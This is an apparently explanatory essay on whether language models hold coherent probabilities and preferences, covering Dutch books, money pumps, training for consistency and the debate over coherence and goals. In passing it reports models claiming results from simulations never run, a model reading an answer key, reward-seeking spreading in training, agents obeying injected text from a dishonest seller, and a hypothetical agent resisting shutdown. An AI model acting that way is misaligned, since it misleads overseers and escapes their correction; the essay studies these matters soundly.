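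Even without instructions, reasoning models tended to choose whichever option paid more on average. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble when its average payout exceeded the sure sum. Models without reasoning mode often barely responded to the amounts. Reasoning may therefore make preferences coherent by replacing a vague inclination with a simple rule. Such a rule would work well for money but less well for religion or personal freedom.

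A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose $30. When the researchers told it to act angry, it answered "Indifferent". More generally, inducing emotions lowered compliance with the axioms somewhat, and stronger emotions lowered it more.

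Reasoning also did not prevent a simple inconsistency. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode on, for the most it would pay for small items such as a mug and the least it would accept to sell them. It would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17. People usually show the opposite pattern and ask more for something they own. The model may have assumed that a seller wants to get rid of the item, but its selling price stayed low when the researchers described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy.

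Buchanan and Foster's models did very well on the more familiar tests, even without reasoning mode. After a correction for the order of the options, none of the models preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. Eleven of the 12 models also avoided cycles in at least 95% of the cases where one could arise, and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided them in 86%. These options differ in only two numbers, so a model can rank them with a simple formula.

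The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to the other two. Adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change in the odds.

| Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 |
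| Qwen3-8B | 0.644 | Qwen3-14B | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | GPT-4o | 0.301 |

GPT-4o's score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 5.6. A change of that size would turn an even split between two portfolios into 85% to 15%, but would reduce a 99% to 1% preference only to about 95% to 5%. The added option therefore changes which portfolio a model favours only when the choice is close. Where the favourite stays the same, the model's choices still fit a single ranking.

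The larger model scores worse in every row, but for Llama and Qwen this may mostly reflect stronger preferences. The score depends on the absolute change in the logarithm of the odds, and a model with stronger preferences starts with larger odds. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the same difference between portfolios affected the larger Qwen model about twice as much as the smaller one, and the larger Llama model about four times as much. Adjusting for this roughly removes the larger model's disadvantage in Qwen and reverses it in Llama. It doesn't remove GPT-4o's disadvantage, because GPT-4o responded slightly less than GPT-4o mini to differences between portfolios.

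| Study | Measure of preference coherence | Models | Effect of size or reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles, fit of utilities, and lotteries | 23 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | More capable models were more coherent on every measure |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether win rates ever fall as an option improves | 16 model settings, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | No steady effect of size; reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5 |
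| Wasson and colleagues | Whether choices between moral wrongs fit a ranking | Five models without reasoning mode | Not tested; GPT-5.2 did best |
| Tak and colleagues | Compliance with four axioms | Small models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 | Reasoning raised compliance |
| Buchanan and Foster | Transitivity, and stability when an inferior option is added | 12 models without reasoning mode | Transitivity was high at all sizes; larger models were less stable in three pairs, partly because some had stronger preferences |

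## Whether anyone can profit from a model's incoherence

No model lost any money in the experiments described so far. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could trade at the prices they collected, so their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. Nobody placed bets against ChatGPT either. Asher and Bhar inferred that it was open to Dutch books from answers in which it failed to recognise that some sentences meant the same thing.

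### What an exploiter needs

To make money from a model's incoherent probabilities or preferences, an exploiter needs several things to be true at once:

- The model trades at the values it states.
- It is willing to both buy and sell.
- The stakes are large enough to cover the exploiter's costs.
- The model goes on trading without correcting its values.
- Neither the model nor its owner notices the pattern.

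A model might fail the first condition by writing "60%" when asked the chance of rain, then offering only 45 cents for a $1 rain ticket when it has money to spend. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) investigates a similar gap in medical diagnosis by comparing models' stated probabilities with their decisions. It collects the two in separate sessions so that neither can influence the other.

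The second condition matters because incoherence can also work in a model's favour. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and only sells tickets at those odds. A customer who buys both tickets pays the model $1.10 and is certain to get back only $1. Bookmakers set their odds this way on purpose. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, GPT-5.4's estimates for success and failure added up to 110% on average, so it would tend to lose money as a buyer and make money as a seller.

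The LessWrong post *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that a money pump also fails if past trades change what the agent wants now. Another forum post, *Weird Things About Money*, adds that money-pump arguments assume that something works as money for the agent. A language model usually spends somebody else's money, so the account's owner has a reason to stop the trading even if every trade fits the model's preferences.

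### One Dutch book with costs added

Andrews and Sarkar's stock example shows how little it can take to remove a profit. Suppose a bettor buys $1 tickets on the two narrow ranges of returns, for 40 and 38.33 cents, and sells the model a $1 ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents.

| Terms | Bettor pays for two tickets | Bettor receives for one ticket | Fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No costs | 78.33¢ | 81.67¢ | 0 | Certain gain of 3.34¢ |
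| Fee of 1.5¢ per ticket | 78.33¢ | 81.67¢ | 4.5¢ | Certain loss of 1.16¢ |
| Model sells 1.5¢ above its estimate and buys 1.5¢ below it | 81.33¢ | 80.17¢ | 0 | Certain loss of 1.16¢ |
| Model won't buy the wide ticket | 78.33¢ | 0 | 0 | Gain of 21.67¢ or loss of 78.33¢ |

The third row shows a bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader buys and sells. In the last row, the bettor is left with an ordinary gamble that pays only if the return falls in one of the two narrow ranges.

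The break-even fee is 1.11 cents per ticket, the same as the arbitrage profit. The two are always equal because a fee of one cent per $1 ticket takes one cent from every dollar staked, whichever bets the bettor chooses. No Dutch book makes money once the fee is as large as the arbitrage profit. The arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B was below half a cent on 85 of the 100 stock-days, so ordinary fees would protect it most of the time. Even without fees, a bettor would have to stake about $48,000 against it to be sure of winning $100. On forecasts ten years ahead, a bettor who had to leave money on deposit until the tickets paid out would probably lose more in interest than the average profit of 0.8 cents per dollar.

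Fees wouldn't protect every model. The fee would have to be about 20 cents per ticket to protect Mistral Small 3.2, and 11.5 cents to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro on its two forecasts about a blockade of Taiwan.

### A repair that treats answers as votes

Researchers have rarely run a series of trades against a language model. Instead, they usually calculate what a bettor could have won from its answers to separate questions.

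*Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) describes the problem as a growing safety concern because people are starting to use models in tasks such as automated negotiation. It proposes a "rationality layer", software that combines a model's varying answers much as an election combines votes. For probabilities, the layer samples the model's answers and derives a coherent set from them. For preferences, it finds which option wins each pairwise vote. It then divides the options into an upper and a lower group so that the votes favour the upper group as strongly as possible, and divides those groups again to resolve any cycles.

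A model that always follows the resulting ranking is safe from the simple money pump, but the layer has to overrule some of the model's choices. If the model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, any ranking contradicts at least one of those choices, and the votes are too evenly matched to show which one to overrule. The ranking must also stay the same between sessions. If the layer samples the model again each time, a close vote could go the other way, and a trader could charge the model to swap in one session and to swap back in another.

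Sampling would improve the probabilities of a model like GPT-OSS-120B less, because its answers hardly vary. The layer would also need to move the whole set of probabilities to a nearby coherent one.

### How much inconsistent shoppers could lose

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index, which measures in money how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are. Suppose a shopper buys these two baskets of fruit.

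| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a pear | $2 | $1 |
| Basket bought | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears |
| Cost of that basket | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $8 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper chose the first basket although the second was $2 cheaper, and in week 2 they did the reverse. If the prices keep alternating and the fruit doesn't spoil, a trader can buy the second basket for $8 in week 1 and sell it to the shopper for $10 in week 2, then buy the first basket for $8 and sell it for $10 in week 3.

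Write p₁ and p₂ for the two weeks' prices, x₁ and x₂ for the baskets, and p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. The index for this pair of purchases is

(p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)) / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here that is $4 out of $20, or 20%. As Andrews says, such an index measures what an adversary could extract in principle. It can also change sharply when one basket changes slightly, because buying a basket reveals a preference for it over another only if the shopper could have afforded the other one instead.

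Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to households' food purchases. They found many inconsistencies, but most could be exploited for only a little money, and their statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. So one reason people are seldom exploited this way may be that there is little money to gain from it.

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum post, suggests other reasons why clear examples are hard to find: the conditions may be too specific for anyone to find and use, or people may be good at spotting this kind of trick. The post offers only near misses, such as bank overdraft fees and the exploitation of addiction. In a LessWrong discussion of whether human choice has to be transitive, commenters argued that vague and unstable preferences also protect people, and that someone led around a cycle will probably get tired and give up after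 a few steps.

Some of these protections are weaker for AI systems. Software doesn't get tired of trading, and a model with no record of earlier sessions can't recognise a trick it has seen before. An exploiter can also automate the search for contradictions and collect gains too small to interest a human swindler.

Yet the few budget experiments on models don't suggest large losses. Andrews reports results from Yiting Chen and co-authors' 2023 tests of GPT-3.5, which used a related index where 1 means that contradictory choices waste none of the budget. The model averaged more than 0.997 in all four areas tested, including food and risk, which means roughly that its contradictions wasted less than 0.3% of its budget. It also did better than people in comparable experiments. However, each task involved only two goods, which leaves little room for complicated contradictions. Andrews also cites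 a 2025 study in which giving models specialised roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their purchases substantially less consistent. An exploiter who could choose the model's role might therefore find more inconsistency to exploit.

### How trading agents have lost money

Two projects from 2025 show how AI agents lose money when they trade. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold some at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. After an employee questioned the discounts, the model announced it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

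The other project was *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers in which AI agents shopped for customers. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained far more from replying quickly than from offering better quality. Some models also sent their payments to a dishonest business whose messages contained text designed to override the models' instructions.

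Rabinowicz gives a test for telling such losses apart from Dutch books and money pumps. In a true case of either, the exploiter needs no knowledge that the victim lacks. The losses in these two projects mostly had other causes.

| Loss | Likely cause | Would coherent values have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling cubes below cost | Missing information | No |
| Giving discounts on request | Persuasion | No, a coherent agent may care a lot about pleasing customers |
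| Bringing back discounts after ending them | Failure to keep to a plan | Perhaps, if the agent's aims had really changed back and forth |
| Taking the first offer | Too little searching | No |
| Paying a dishonest business | Instructions from the other party | No |

The third row mainly reflects unreliability on long tasks. A coherent agent can also lose money because of its preferences. *Weird Things About Money* gives the example of an agent that likes risk, so others can charge it for the chance to gamble.

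This evidence is limited because both projects used models that are now well out of date, and because reports like these describe striking failures, so a steady loss of a few cents per trade might have gone unnoticed. But the losses fit Bales's expectation that people who want to exploit an AI system will usually have easier methods than a money pump. Anthropic reduced the shop's losses in a later phase by using newer models and making them check costs before quoting a price, which had nothing to do with making their preferences coherent.

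### What a shared ledger changes

A bookmaker has the best chance of profiting from a model that answers related questions in separate sessions, because the model can't compare its new price with earlier ones. Filbry and colleagues attribute contradictions between conversations to the lack of a lasting, shared set of beliefs. They recommend that AI systems used in science carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

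A trading system could keep a ledger of the tickets it has bought and sold. Before accepting a trade, software would add up what all the tickets would pay in each possible outcome. Suppose Gemini had already bought the Taiwan blockade ticket for 35 cents. Buying the opposite ticket for 88 cents would bring the total cost to $1.23, and the two tickets together would pay exactly $1 whatever happened, so the software would reject the trade. This safeguard works even if the model's beliefs remain incoherent, much as Thornley's policy protects an agent that remembers what it has turned down.

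But banning all certain losses would be too strict. Suppose a model buys a rain ticket for 60 cents, then lowers its estimate of the chance of rain to 30% after a new weather report. If someone offers 40 cents for the ticket, the model should sell. Selling locks in a loss of 20 cents, but the expected loss from keeping the ticket is larger. The software therefore has to allow certain losses when there is good reason for the model to revise its estimate, and this gives an exploiter an incentive to invent reasons. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, a stranger's gut feeling was enough to shift GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts.

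The system could instead record the probabilities it has given and keep later answers consistent with them. But then the first answer constrains all the others, and an exploiter who asks the first question can try to distort the answer. It would be safer to ask the model about all the related events in one message, store the answers and quote prices only from that set. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts this way, but a developer's software could do it automatically whenever a user asked about one event.

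Either kind of ledger must identify differently worded tickets that cover the same event, such as "at least 1,000 deaths" and a death toll that "reaches four figures". It must also update before the next trade begins, because otherwise two sessions that consult it at the same moment could each buy one half of a losing pair.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. When Filbry and colleagues gave models a problem that required a simulation, the models identified the need for one but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

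## What training and longer tasks do to coherence

A ledger protects a model's money without making the model more coherent, but training can change the model itself. If incoherent answers score badly, training should make them rarer, even if nobody designed it to do so and no bookmaker is involved.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A forecaster can always improve its Brier score by removing a contradiction. For example, the agent that gives rain 60% and no rain 50% can lower both figures by five points, to 55% and 45%. The table shows the scores of the original and corrected forecasts (lower is better).

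| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 60%, no rain 50% | 0.2050 | 0.3050 |
| Rain 55%, no rain 45% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

The coherent forecast scores better by 0.0025 whether or not it rains. A training process that rewards low Brier scores therefore rewards coherence, although it never compares the two answers. But the reward is small, and it shrinks with the square of the error. If the two figures total 101% instead of 110%, correcting them gains only 0.000025. Knowing more about the weather improves the score far more. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster that moves from 55% and 45% to 80% and 20% improves its average score by 0.0625. So we should expect this kind of training to reduce large contradictions but have little effect on small ones.

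Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and trained Qwen3-8B on them by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model gave its best guess and the probability q that the guess was right. A right guess earned 1 point plus 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong guess lost q². A model whose guess has a 30% chance of being right scores best, on average, by reporting 30%.

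This reward has no explicit term for coherence. The researchers afterwards tested for it with Paleka and colleagues' ten rules, using yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. Each score is the average gain a trader could guarantee.

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" fits A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
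| Two wordings get the same figure | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Scores improved on nine of the ten rules, so the gain carried over to a new kind of question, but it was modest. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, while the detailed results in its appendix show 15%. On a second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, violations fell by only 4%. After training, the average score was still more than twice 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure.

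It is odd that results on the simplest rule got worse. A score of 0.043 is roughly what a forecaster gets by giving an event and its opposite 60% each, and 0.063 corresponds to about 62% each. The mix of questions may be part of the reason, since nearly all of them required a name or a place with one probability attached, and only about 2,000 required the probability of a yes-or-no event. A model can become much better at judging its own guesses without learning that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

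The result also depends on rewarding the stated probability. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct guesses, the model's probabilities became so poor that it would have scored better by stating 0% every time.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines the gap between good choices and good beliefs more closely. In its games, a familiar key usually works, but sometimes the player should switch to a hammer. Training that rewarded only the outcome closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible player, on problems the model hadn't seen. Yet the model didn't get better at weighing evidence, and its behaviour moved away from the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold, in whichever direction earned more reward. When the hammer was rarely needed, training made matters worse by cutting the model's already small probability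 of using it by a quarter to a half. Training cannot reward an action the model never tries, and trying the alternatives was one of the conditions for losses to make a model coherent.

### Training for consistency itself

Developers can also reward coherence directly. Andrews traces this work back to Betz and Richardson, who found in 2023 that language models became more probabilistically coherent when they trained on their own output. Their models learned from synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions. In 2026 Qiu and co-authors trained language models to imitate the predictions of a program that applied Bayes' rule. According to Andrews's summary, the gains generalised to new tasks. But these were gains in performance, and a model can perform better while remaining open to Dutch books.

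Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, examined a rule about how beliefs should change over time. A coherent forecaster can't expect its probability to move in a particular direction, because if it expects to be less confident later, it should be less confident now. The researchers had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session. Its own answers gave it no new information about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't have drifted on average. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

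Kim and colleagues then used one set of commonsense questions to train the model to give, from the start, the probabilities it would otherwise have reached a few answers later. Drift fell sharply on new questions of that kind, and also on science questions and a general exam. The same happened with a second model, OLMo 3 7B. However, the tests used the same question format as the training, and the study didn't check whether answers to *different* questions were consistent with each other.

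Part of the drift may come from the unusual prompt. Llama got 78% of the commonsense questions right when asked once, but only 50% when told to produce a series of answers. The problem largely went away when the model was first shown one or more answers it had given separately.

More stable beliefs weren't always better. Kim and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

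| Method | General exam | Science questions | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, before training | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| After training, one earlier answer shown | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| After training, five earlier answers shown | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Calibration error with one earlier answer halved on the exam but rose by more than half on the science questions. This makes sense because the model is trained to match its own later output, which may be wrong.

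*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers have trained models to respond in the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. This training seems well suited to the problem Andrews and Sarkar found, where a remark about coffee or a phone battery changed a forecast. But the paper cites evidence that such training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

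In a 2026 position paper, Pres and co-authors argue that many of the things people want from language models amount to requirements that answers to related questions be consistent with each other, and that developers should optimise for these requirements directly. They are making the case for a research programme, so how far the gains would spread remains an open question.

Improvements in coherence may not spread far. Paleka and colleagues' corrections, which involved no training, reliably helped only with the rules they targeted, most of all the rule about opposites. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewarding accuracy brought small gains on most rules but a loss on opposites. Dragonevskiy's penalty for simple contradictions helped with some more complicated ones but not others. A developer who wants broad coherence would probably have to penalise many kinds of contradiction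 at once.

### Penalties that need no right answers

Andrews proposes three penalties that would do this. Each is zero when the model's answers fit some coherent set of beliefs, preferences, or both together. None requires knowing the right answer, so a developer could generate unlimited practice problems. A second model could search for problems on which the first contradicts itself.

In training, the penalty for incoherent stated probabilities is the arbitrage profit they allow. This penalty has an advantage over the Brier score because it shrinks more slowly as the model improves. When the total probability given to rain and no rain falls from 110% to 101%, the arbitrage profit falls to a tenth of its former value, while the gain in Brier score from correcting the forecast falls to a hundredth.

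**Spending choices.** Here the penalty is the smallest share of each budget we would have to ignore to remove the contradictions. The shopper described earlier spent $10 each week on one basket of fruit when the other cost $8. If we counted only $8 of each $10, neither purchase would show a clear preference for the more expensive basket, so the penalty is 20%. Andrews notes that the penalty can miss a contradiction when the rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, but such ties are extremely unlikely when prices are drawn at random.

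**Bets of different sizes.** A model might have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences but fail to use them together. To test this, a developer gives the model a budget to buy tickets that each pay $1 if a particular kind of weather occurs.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60¢ | 40¢ | $56 | 60 | 50 |
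| Round 2 | 40¢ | 60¢ | $16 | 10 | 20 |

The purchases pass the spending test, because the model couldn't have afforded the round 1 tickets in round 2. But suppose the model doesn't seek risk. Then buying more of the pricier ticket makes sense in round 1 only if the model thinks the chance of rain is at least 60%, and in round 2 only if it thinks the chance is at most 40%, so no single probability explains both purchases. The penalty is one-sixth because cutting the 60 rain tickets by that fraction would leave 50, equal to the number of dry tickets, and remove the contradiction.

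Andrews knows of no experiment that has applied this last test to a language model, and he hasn't tried any of the three penalties in training. The closest evidence he cites is from Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who worked with a model for numerical data rather than text. They trained it further on artificial purchases that contained no contradictions, and it became substantially better at predicting what consumers would choose.

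The penalties would have to be combined with another reward because, as Andrews points out, a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and preferences.

### Success over many steps

Commercial developers have a much clearer reason to improve long-task reliability, because customers pay for finished work. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

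The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and other researchers introduced in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

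This progress requires making fewer mistakes or fixing more of them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and each one ruins the task unless fixed, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without any repairs. Fixing 19 of every 20 mistakes in time raises that chance to 95%. The improvement here comes from repairing mistakes, which an agent can do well even if its preferences are incoherent.

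Suppose a coding agent is building a website and prefers blue to green, green to red and red to blue. It will keep changing the colour forever if it reconsiders every hour, but the cycle does no harm if it picks a colour, writes the decision down and moves on. Gustafsson's academic could have escaped the dean in much the same way, by keeping to a plan. The next day another customer may ask the same model to take a similar website offline, and it can do that equally well. Neither job requires the model to have a fixed ranking of websites, let alone a utility function over everything that might happen.

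Measured coherence doesn't seem to have improved as fast as success on long tasks. The newest models didn't do best in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, although one would expect them to if long tasks required coherent probabilities across sessions. That comparison is rough, however.

Jhaveri and colleagues think long tasks will nonetheless make models more coherent in a different sense. Such tasks involve failed attempts, and after each one an agent must persist, change its approach, ask for help, take a shortcut or give up. An agent that responds to failure unpredictably will do this badly. In their experiments, simply rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B made it 38 percentage points more likely to read an answer key. Training the model on its own narrated solutions made it express less frustration and break rules less often. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but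 long tasks plausibly do reward agents that keep pursuing the assigned goal by acceptable means after things go wrong.

### Which traits spread during training

Training improves some of these properties and not others partly because it spreads habits that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and checks its work in 50 of them. Of the attempts with a check, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of those without. Checking therefore appears in 60% of the successes, so if training copied only the successful attempts, the habit would spread from 50% of attempts to 60%. A habit that was equally common among successes and failures would not become more or less frequent.

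Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In the example, that is 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, yet the equation accurately accounted for changes in features of the model's internal activity. A trait can therefore spread without being useful if it tends to accompany something that is.

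Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

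For example, if 1,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick has only ten chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 1,000. Checking one's work is one such strategy. Another is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and providing it. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to arrive at the same hypothesis, that enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

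Evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect.

For training to make a system more coherent, reward has to depend on coherence. Reliability on long tasks earns reward directly. Probabilistic coherence earns some when developers score stated probabilities against outcomes, and little or none when they score only the resulting choices. Rewarding fewer mistakes can raise or lower error-incoherence, because the reward doesn't distinguish random mistakes from repeated ones. Agreement between sessions earns nothing unless someone compares the sessions, as Andrews's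 penalties would require.

A model's preferences about kayaks, paintings and asteroid strikes rarely affect its training score. If the training text doesn't fully explain why these preferences are coherent, the coherence may accompany some other trait that training rewards, such as reward-seeking. A model that sought reward in every task would choose more consistently because training had rewarded that aim in many different tasks, and money pumps would have had no role in making it consistent.

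## Whether coherence shows that a system has goals

Many people have inferred that if training produced a model with perfectly coherent preferences, that model would also be goal-directed, choosing its actions for the outcomes they bring about.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't follow, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator controls its motors, so that it twitches left or right once a second for three seconds. There are eight possible histories, and the robot happens to twitch left, right, right. We can then define this utility function:

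U(history) = 1 if the history is "left, right, right", and 0 for the other seven.

The robot's history has a utility of 1, the highest available, so the robot has maximised U. If it had broken down after two seconds or twitched right, right, left, we could have written a different function that gives 1 to that history. We can do this for any behaviour, so saying that the robot maximises utility doesn't rule out anything it might do.

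An agent that wanted to twitch as often as possible might repair itself, stockpile batteries and stop people from switching it off. The random robot does none of this, although its behaviour fits a utility function equally well. AI Impacts accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the problem with an everyday example before replying to it. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, like the victim of a money pump. But nobody has exploited the traveller, because they wanted the trip.

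### Utilities that depend only on outcomes

Shah's recipe works because the utility function can depend on every detail of what happened. The recipe is much weaker if utility can depend only on simple features of the outcome. Suppose each twitch moves the robot one step, and utility can depend only on where it ends up. If the robot twitches left, right, right, it ends up one step to the right of where it started.

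If a robot's twitches moved it one step right because it wanted to reach that spot, we can predict what it will do from a different start. Placed two steps further right, it should make two left twitches and one right twitch to reach the same spot. If it repeated its original twitches instead, it would end up two steps past the spot, and we could reject the idea that it wanted to be there. Attributing a specific goal to the robot therefore makes the claim that it maximises utility testable.

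The restriction must also exclude functions that give every place the same utility, because they still fit any behaviour. It is also hard to decide how strict the restriction should be. Utility that depends only on the final state of the world can't describe someone who wants to visit Paris and come home, while utility that can depend on the whole history can describe anything. Any rule in between requires a judgement about which features count as simple.

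More importantly, the restriction assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which is much of what the argument was meant to prove. One commenter on Shah's essay imagined teenagers trading in a pretend stock market who don't care about the money and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers. They would accept trades that were certain to lose money, without making any mistake by their own standards. Another commenter replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who did care about it. That is a good point about markets, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

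Training could provide the missing assumption. Reinforcement learning that scores outcomes will tend to remove a preference for going round in circles, because that behavior scores badly. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he objects to deriving this from coherence theorems, because the argument depends on how people will train AI.

### Grace's reply and Shah's answer

Grace replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but predicting AI requires knowing what is likely. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more common even if it ruled out no behaviour.

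She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. For example, two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. A twitching creature might similarly have conflicting preferences, and its behaviour would change if it resolved them.

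Grace gives a more realistic example, in which an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant actually prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has reason by its own standards to change.

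Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, though she doesn't claim to know how strong the effect is. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will then have much the same aims as before but waste less in pursuing them. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses the last one's plans.

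Shah answered that this argument works if the agent already cares about something fairly simple, but that this assumes some goal-directedness from the start. He had been disputing the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must care about something. He wasn't sure the claim was true of expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists, or of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

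By the end of the exchange, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence might strengthen an agent's existing goals, to an unknown degree, but gives no reason to expect a system without goals to develop them. Grace had already noted in her essay that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that both sides were relying on an idea nobody had explained. In his view, we don't yet know what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a theorem, to maximise expected utility. Grace's reply requires preferences inside the agent that are separate from its behaviour. But she suggests that whether something is a preference depends on whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. This also describes behaviour, so Shah's recipe may apply to it too.

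Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about the best way to manage them. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about how livers work. Ngo worried that people who think about an AI's goals in terms of utility make the same mistake, when they should study the concepts and desires that produce its behaviour.

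Another commenter replied that health points could be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first, even if nobody could define damage precisely. Ngo accepted this and compared it to how economists use utility. On his view, then, utility can still be useful for predicting an agent's choices, but a utility function fitted to those choices may reveal little about what produces them.

### Goals without coherence

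An agent can have goals without coherent preferences, as humans do. Grace notes that humans remain stubbornly incoherent about Allais's gambles. Someone who chooses Gamble 2 and then Gamble 3 may still spend ten years becoming a surgeon, and apply to another medical school if the first rejects them. Gustafsson's academic has cyclic preferences about three job offers, but presumably worked hard to get those offers. A preferential gap doesn't stop anyone from pursuing a goal either.

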